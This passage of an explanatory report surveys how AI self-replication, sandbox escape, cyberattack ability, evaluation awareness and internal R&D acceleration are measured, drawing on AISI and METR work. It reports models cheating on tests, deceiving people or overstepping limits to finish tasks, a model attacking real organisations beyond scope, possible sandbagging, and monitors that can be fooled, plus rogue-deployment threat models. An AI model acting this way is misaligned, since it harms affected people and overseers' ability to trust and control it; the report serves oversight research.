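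The largest omission for autonomy is inference compute, which a model uses when it runs. A company can run an agent for days, or a thousand agents in parallel, without increasing the model's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity, because newer chips also have better memory and communication. The data centre and chip databases include the hardware used for inference, but they cannot show how a company divides it between research agents and customers.

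These databases are more useful for interpreting other indicators. They can help show whether a faster rise in the capabilities index comes from more chips or from AI systems speeding up research, although public estimates for any one company are still rough.

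## Direct tests of loss-of-control abilities

A model with a high general score and a lot of training compute may still lack the skills it would need to operate outside human control. It would need to obtain computers to run on, money to pay for them and a copy of its own weights, the learned values that make up the model. Evaluators can test each skill separately by setting a task in a simulated or restricted environment and recording how often models succeed. These tests can show which skills models still lack, whereas a general index mixes these skills with mathematics and science questions.

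Evaluators usually instruct the model to attempt these tasks. A high score is therefore evidence that the model could do them, not that it would try to on its own.

### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation founded in 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. Companies give AISI access through an API, which lets it send requests to a model without holding the model's weights. AISI gets some of this access before public release, or with different safeguards from the public version.

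AISI warns that its results may understate what models can do. It often cannot fine-tune them, does not give them all the computing power they could use, and does not always build a scaffold suited to each model. When it improved the scaffold for a leading model, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

RepliBench, AISI's test of self-replication, has 20 evaluations in four areas: obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto new computers, and keeping it running there. In some tasks the model has to buy computing power from a cloud provider or pass the identity checks that financial services require. The trends report tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded at these less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

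This average combines very different results across stages. The five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled with copying a model and maintaining access. Weakness in the late stages matters because a system would have to complete the whole sequence. If there were four independent steps, a model that succeeded 60% of the time at each would complete all four 13% of the time. A model that succeeded 90% of the time at the two early steps and 30% at the two late ones would also average 60%, but it would complete all four only 7% of the time.

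A real system would also have to avoid detection throughout. AISI cautions that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate itself in the real world, because the tasks are simplified. The rise from 5% to 60% is good evidence that the component skills improved quickly, but the late-stage scores are a better guide to how close models are to combining them.

These figures are also old. AISI planned to publish the trends report regularly, but its list of posts up to late October 2026 includes no second edition. The published RepliBench trend therefore ends before models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI has since introduced other direct tests, including SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of the isolated environments that evaluators and companies run them in.

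### Time horizons for cyber tasks

AISI's more recent trend figures are for hacking, which could help a system take over computers without permission and could also help human criminals. AISI applied METR's time-horizon method to tasks in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a small, self-contained system. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

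AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which raises the implied growth from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year.

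The faster estimate does not depend on any single model, since leaving out any one gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's results on software tasks. This agreement offers some reassurance about the choice of tasks, but less about the method, because both estimates use largely the same one.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then so far above the trend that AISI could barely measure their abilities. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

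AISI got usable horizons for these models only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the models succeed too often for the calculation to work. A fixed limit makes models from different years comparable, but the resulting horizons are well below what the models can do with more tokens. The limit probably also hides some of the growth, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens.

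Cheating can push scores in the other direction. AISI looked for cyber test runs in which models broke the rules or avoided the intended solution, and found some for all five models it examined. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI considers these figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases.

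### Simulated company networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. These tests are closer than single tasks to the sustained independent work that dangerous autonomy would involve. In the trends report, models were increasingly able to complete the easiest of the first three stages of one range but rarely completed the next two. By May 2026, a later version of Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step range called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Both ranges represent small networks with no active defence.

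AISI then built harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models received an objective and no further human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

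OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off during the tests, and the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result is strong evidence that the models can pursue a difficult technical goal for many hours, but it does not show that they could do so unnoticed in a well-defended company. The two newer models have already saturated Zero Energy.

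### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI, a social enterprise based in Beijing, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it launched with a report for the third quarter of 2025. The platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The launch post, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, calls it the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks and argues that one-off outside tests cannot show change over time.

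Covering Chinese and Western companies together is useful because a list of only American models could miss dangerous abilities spreading elsewhere. AISI's results suggest that such abilities spread within months. In July 2026, AISI found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For openly downloadable models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

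Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. One possible reason is that a company can often reduce misuse by training a model to refuse certain requests or by adding a filter. Preventing loss of control depends more on how the model behaves during ordinary, permitted work, where there may be no suspicious request to block.

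The finding that safety has stagnated is separate from AISI's rising RepliBench scores, which measure ability. Together they are more worrying than either alone, because a more capable model can do more damage if it behaves no more reliably than its predecessor. However, the two programmes test different things over different periods, so their results cannot be combined into a single estimate of risk.

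### Funding, access and unnamed models

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it doesn't depend on AI companies for money, but it does need them for access to unreleased models. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as voluntary, and Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes that AISI has no power to approve or ban a model. A company can therefore avoid an unwelcome result before release by withholding the model. Once a model is openly downloadable, its developer can't prevent testing, because anyone can test it.

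Withholding a result after a test seems harder. AISI has published cheating rates for named OpenAI and Anthropic models, and in September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The companies may have agreed to publication, but they evidently do not block all unfavourable results.

The trends report, by contrast, names no models or companies. AISI says it wanted to show overall trends, not compare developers, and anonymity may also make companies more willing to cooperate. But readers cannot tell whether the two models that passed 60% on RepliBench came from the same company. They also cannot compare those scores with the same models' time horizons, or check them against a company's statement that its model was below a capability threshold.

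AISI's 2026 posts name most but not all of the models they discuss. One of the newest models in its December tests appears only under the codename DERWENT, and AISI did not disclose its developer, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网, 2026).

### Models that notice the test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That figure does not show how often the model concluded that it was in a test, or whether it behaved differently as a result. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, as 凤凰网 also reported.

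Anthropic's own audit of the model came closer to measuring an effect. Its investigators examined the model's internal activity and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Readers cannot correct for awareness without knowing whether it made the model look safer or less safe.

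OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Many people had feared the opposite, that models would behave better when tested. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs, but in only 5% to 24% of real cases.

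Success depended most on how a model interpreted the test's purpose. When it correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. This fell to 23% when it interpreted the test as one of resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, though the comparison covered only six models and the test only roughly matched real cases. The test was therefore useful for ranking models, even though it gave the wrong failure rate.

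This problem matters less when a model succeeds at a test of ability. A model cannot complete a difficult task just by realising that the task is artificial, so success is still evidence of ability unless the model cheated. Failures are harder to interpret because the model may be deliberately underperforming, which is known as sandbagging. AISI found that some models can sandbag when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging without being told to, but the search could miss a model that did not write down its intention. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report, described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. A low score on a test like RepliBench is therefore weaker evidence of safety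 than a high score is of danger.

It is also risky to dismiss bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real, as an incident in July 2026 shows. AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a cyber task with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

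*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated.

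More realistic tests would help, but OpenAI warns that an environment that seems real to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. This is a particular problem for long-running indicators, because newer models may recognise an unchanged test more often, but scores from a more realistic version are not directly comparable with the old ones.

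## Outside assessments inside the companies

Tests by outside evaluators usually cover models that a company has released or is about to release. They don't show how the company uses its newest models in its own work, or how quickly it is improving them. In 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that four companies were using internally. In a separate assessment that year, it used Anthropic's private records to estimate whether AI was speeding up the company's research. In both cases METR reached its own conclusions, but the companies controlled how much of their private evidence it could publish.

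### The Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies used agents in their own work. METR could also read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work through a problem.

METR's Frontier Risk Report concerns agents that intentionally cause harm inside an AI company. According to METR's announcement, carried in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, its findings cover means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed).

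METR judged the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. One challenge was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents did best when progress was easy to check, as in finding security flaws or making code run faster. On such work they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In a benchmark called MirrorCode, for example, agents recreated complex programs without seeing the original code. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do, all of which an agent would need to act against its own company for long.

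To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. It rated each incident on how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and what the agent had done to avoid detection. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

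METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour, which makes its conclusions less vulnerable to models detecting that they are being tested. However, a collection of incidents can't show how often agents misbehave, because it includes only what someone noticed. METR also depended on the companies to report cases that were not public.

On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that its quality varied and an attacker could disable or fool it. The most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so METR thought monitoring their reasoning was likely to work.

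METR judged from these findings that agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It also judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

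The upper limit is the more useful part of this judgement because it shows what a company's defences could still handle. But it depends on someone actively investigating, and a company that doesn't suspect anything may not start an investigation in time.

METR also wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report. A reader can't tell whether the evidence the companies withheld was more worrying than what was published. METR nevertheless said its depth of access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed. It wants to assess whole companies periodically in this way, which it considers much more promising than assessing one model at a time at public release, when a company may already have been using the model for months.

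### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's records

The second assessment was narrower and deeper. METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free model usage, most of which went to analysing the data.

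*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a summary by METR of what METR saw. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on how efficiently it trained its models, and figures on training compute, staff numbers, code production and spending on AI agents. METR read internal surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

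METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff on broad topics agreed beforehand, which excluded some particularly sensitive matters. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting data for METR and commenting on its analysis. METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. Their help probably prevented misunderstandings, but it also meant that employees of the company being assessed taught METR how to interpret much of the data.

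Anthropic withheld information in a small number of cases. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't test the unreleased models itself and didn't ask to. The Anthropic assessment therefore depended more on the company's own measurements than the Frontier Risk Report had.

### Anthropic's version of the index

METR's main public evidence is a series of scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic built it from Epoch AI's public code. According to "Epoch AI", a set of notes on the organisation and its index, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic.

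Relatively few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so scores on Anthropic's index are not comparable with scores on Epoch's. This matters less for measuring acceleration, which only requires comparing Anthropic's models with one another.

Anthropic can add harder internal benchmarks before its models saturate the old ones, and it can test models that outsiders can't access. But outsiders can't inspect the questions or rerun the tests. If Anthropic's researchers increasingly chose training methods that improved results on these benchmarks, the scores would rise faster than the models' general ability, and outsiders couldn't detect this from the scores alone.

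### How a ratio of slopes gives 1.9

METR compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025. Acceleration is the later slope divided by the earlier one:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before October 2025

METR wrote that Anthropic had made roughly two years of historical progress in the last year. It estimated that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, so one year at the new pace brings as much progress as 1.9 years at the old one. With invented numbers, scores that had been rising by 10 points a year would now be rising by 19.

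The units cancel out, so doubling every score would leave the ratio unchanged. But if a point near the top of the scale represents a smaller improvement than a point lower down, the later slope is too steep and the ratio too high. The doubts about whether Epoch's scale has equal steps therefore apply to Anthropic's version too.

The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied the assumption about difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. However, Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that nearly all of METR's alternative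 analyses still came out at around twice the earlier pace.

### Models that only the company can see

The estimate also depends on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR knew only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. According to Rodriguez, all three were better than any model the public had seen. When METR published its assessment in November, Model 2 had been finished for at least three months.

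METR needed a date for unreleased models so that it could put internal and public models on one timeline. It found the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees especially useful. That date is also more relevant to AI research automation than the release date, because a model can start speeding up research as soon as researchers can use it.

According to thezvi, an earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's published model reports was about 1.7, and including recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. The internal models matter even more for deciding what kind of change took place, because with public models alone, someone could reasonably argue that scores had jumped once, with the Claude Mythos models, and then continued at their old pace.

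A single jump in scores can look like acceleration. Suppose scores normally rise by 10 points a year, but one unusually large model adds an extra 5 points. The gain that year is 15 points, so progress appears 1.5 times as fast even though the underlying pace hasn't changed. The next few models' scores would distinguish a single jump from a lasting change, because they would stay about 5 points above the old trend after a jump but keep moving further above it after a lasting change. METR's newer data made a lasting change more plausible.

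Toby Ord was not fully convinced. He pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that, he interpreted the scores as showing progress about 1.4 times as fast as before. Rodriguez considered this the strongest objection she had seen. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR's conclusion did not rest mainly on the scores, which were the only part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. This may well be true, but it does not refute Ord's interpretation of the public evidence.

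Public indicators cannot resolve the disagreement. Epoch's index showed no second acceleration by mid-September 2026, but it had no scores for Anthropic's internal models. A company could speed up considerably before the public data showed it, particularly if the company kept its best models internal for longer.

### Was the earlier period unusually slow?

METR's comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic was improving unusually slowly in those months, a return to normal would look like acceleration. A reference pace only a third higher would reduce the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.4.

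METR got the same figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR explains the difference by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than other developers did. Rodriguez's version of the first explanation is that Anthropic may simply have been catching up with its competitors. If so, the 1.9 would be a poor guide to the whole industry's pace, even if it was correct for Anthropic.

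The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result with public data. According to Rodriguez, he had expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced. His check is useful because it did not depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks, though it could not include the unreleased models.

### Why METR's own range is wider

METR's overall conclusion is a judgement based only partly on the slope calculation. Most METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range has no stated probability, and it is wider than the 95% interval because it allows for errors that the interval leaves out.

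The assessment's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives reasons why METR might have overestimated or underestimated the acceleration. METR might have overestimated it by giving too little weight to Anthropic's slow early growth, to causes other than AI, or to the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers. METR might have underestimated it because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index had sometimes understated how much models were improving in practice.

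The index's focus on checkable tasks is probably its most important limitation for tracking progress toward dangerous autonomy. METR was less sure how far the acceleration extended to broader, less clearly specified work. A doubling on the index could therefore coincide with much slower progress in the judgement that researchers need to direct a project.

The index can also miss progress. METR noted that scores on mathematics benchmarks had not accelerated much, even while AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Scores on a nearly saturated benchmark have little room to rise, so they barely reflect such results.

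METR's staff had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because ideas become harder to find and progress depends heavily on more computing power. The private evidence moved most of them towards a doubling, though they disagreed among themselves. Their change of view is some reason to take the conclusion seriously, although readers can't see much of what persuaded them.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

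Faster progress alone does not show that AI caused the speedup. Anthropic could have bought more chips, hired more people or made a discovery unrelated to AI assistance. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, and called this judgement substantially uncertain.

If progress is twice as fast as before, the acceleration is the extra 100%. On the simplest reading of the figure, AI accounts for 80 percentage points of that and everything else for 20, so Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. But the causes may multiply each other's effects, which would make any division between them partly arbitrary.

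METR reached the 80% partly by ruling out alternatives. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not easily explain why it had lasted so long. METR thought AI's share had grown over time.

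The timing also fits the view that AI contributed to the acceleration, since the scores began to rise faster around October 2025, when Claude was becoming able to write code by itself for hours. In interviews, researchers gave a plausible explanation of how AI could have helped. One said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more. But staff at Anthropic disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's reasoning on this point.

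Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that METR's figure gives AI credit for work done by research compute, the computing power that companies use to run experiments. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. He used a model from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research:

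software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research labour includes work by both people and AI. If labour and compute both double, progress also doubles, because the exponents add to 1. If only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. In this example, labour alone produces slightly less than half of the gain, and the rest requires the extra compute. Tadepalli's own estimate of AI's share is also below 50%, and he says the result does not depend on this equation.

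This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because the experiments before a final training run can use far more compute than the run itself, and their budget can grow at a different rate. Part of the dispute is also about what it means for AI to "cause" the acceleration. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is still the original cause. Tadepalli's distinction still matters for policy, because a limit on research compute would slow progress much more in his account than in one where labour drives nearly all the progress. He concludes that his result favours such limits.

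### Why a 12-fold productivity gain is weak evidence

Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects than METR did. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, staff said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Part of the difficulty is that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract of a 2025 randomised trial by METR that showed this. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards they estimated that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown probably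 no longer applies, but the trial shows that people can honestly believe AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic on similar grounds in May. In its February risk report, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey to argue that risks from automated research were low. METR replied that the survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thus discounted both the survey, which seemed reassuring, and the Slack polls, which pointed the other way.

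Even accurate answers would not measure the company's progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt suggested a stricter definition, under which a fourfold gain means the company would be equally happy to give up all its AI assistance in exchange for every technical employee being able to do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were having that large an effect at the time.

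Under Greenblatt's formula, if research labour became 12 times as productive and compute stayed the same, progress would be about 3.9 times as fast. Doubling the rate of progress through labour alone would require labour to be only about 3.5 times as productive. The 12-fold figure is therefore too high to fit METR's central estimate, unless it describes only the parts of people's jobs that AI does best. For example, an employee may write code 12 times as fast but still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

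### Assisted and autonomous research

An October 2026 test by Epoch AI suggests that models can make a more modest contribution to research. One model recovered only 15% of the gain from a method that people had devised, and another recovered only 2%.

Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people, which would explain how the company could be moving twice as fast because of AI despite these results. A model that programs and runs an experiment in an afternoon can greatly help a researcher who already has a good idea, even if the model could not have come up with the idea. But the staff also reported early signs of autonomous contributions in several parts of the training process.

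Together, the test and METR's interviews suggest that in October 2026 AI was speeding up research that people still directed. The feedback loop could begin this way, because research that AI only assists still produces better AI assistants. For AI systems to develop their successors without people, models would have to do much better on their own.

METR looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration in the following 12 months, including shortages of computing power, data and new ideas, and saw no evidence of a significant one. It was not confident in this finding because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

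### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a capability threshold for this kind of acceleration. Rodriguez describes it as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make "two years of progress in one". By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be closely monitoring AI development inside the company.

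In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, a confidential version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also said an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the confidential figures an acceleration of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

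In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger is high.

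Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic later said the same in a filing for its stock-market listing, according to Rodriguez.

METR's number alone could not have settled whether the threshold of 2 had been crossed, because its range of 1.3 to 3 extends well to both sides. The answer also depends on what the threshold counts. If it includes all acceleration, 1.9 is just below it. If it includes only the acceleration that AI causes, and AI causes 80% of the extra speed, overall progress would have to be about 2.25 times as fast to reach it, which is also within METR's range. When the measurement is this imprecise, the threshold works better if the company acts once it has probably been crossed, since waiting for certainty could take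 several more generations of models.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR sent the company a version of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, but it allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk.

In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether any finding depended significantly on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This prevents a company from silently removing an inconvenient fact, but readers still cannot judge whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

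Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was concerned about. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons of the redactions.

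His argument is a good reason not to publish a technique that makes training more efficient. It is a weaker reason to withhold the evidence from everyone outside METR, because a government body or a second group of researchers could examine it confidentially. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for the assessment, and suggested that the US Congress ask for the full report and subpoena Anthropic.

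Anthropic also had an interest in how the report looked. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, in what could have been the largest such sale ever. It's unclear whether this gave Anthropic a reason to prefer stronger or milder findings, since rapid progress might attract investors but evidence that the company had crossed a safety threshold might worry them. The published conclusions were not flattering on safety, and METR said the redacted evidence had strengthened its belief in the acceleration. Both facts count against the suspicion that Anthropic used its redactions to make the findings seem milder.

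### What METR wants companies to disclose

In October 2026, while the assessment was still under way, METR published a more general proposal for keeping the public informed about loss-of-control risks. It sets out high-level questions about the acceleration of AI research that METR believes the public needs to understand to judge those risks. METR then used the questions to organise its conclusions about Anthropic, starting with the pace of progress in capabilities.

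Companies can answer the same questions even if they don't track the same statistic. Anthropic has its own index, and another company may track progress in a completely different way, but each could still explain whether its progress had accelerated and how much of the change came from AI. It would be harder to compare these answers than scores on one scale, but also harder to dismiss them as the product of a single benchmark.

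METR distinguishes transparency about conclusions from transparency about evidence. By its own account, the Anthropic assessment did not achieve transparency about evidence. Transparency about conclusions is still useful, because a regulator that knows a company's research has sped up can ask further questions. But it requires trusting whoever reached the conclusions, and few outside groups have had access like METR's.

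PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises an earlier METR proposal that developers share more about their training processes and the abilities of their internal models, including unreleased ones. A company could share sensitive details only with government bodies, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. Under such a system, McCandlish's concern about helping competitors would justify limiting who sees the evidence but not withholding it from everyone.

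METR recognised that disclosure rules could also backfire by giving companies a reason not to look for risks. A company that never measured its own acceleration would have nothing alarming to report. Fixed questions would help, since a company would at least have to admit that it didn't know the answer. But a company that investigated thoroughly and published a worrying result would still be at a disadvantage if its competitors published nothing.

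## Measurements companies publish about their own research

Until recently, outsiders had little data on how much AI contributed to research inside AI companies. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that public knowledge of automated AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from the companies. OpenAI published its first detailed figures on 6 September.

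Anthropic followed on 17 September with three measurements that it wanted other companies to adopt. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported that Anthropic also explained its methods so that other developers could produce the same figures.

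### How much of the research AI leads

For the first measurement, Anthropic built a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does it without people. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use.

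Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. Anthropic took its evidence from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and its own models rated the work.

Roughly two-thirds of the work was therefore at AL3, with a person still directing it closely. This fits with Anthropic's staff telling METR that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people. The absence of AL5 work is only mildly reassuring, because research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR criticised the company for overlooking this possibility.

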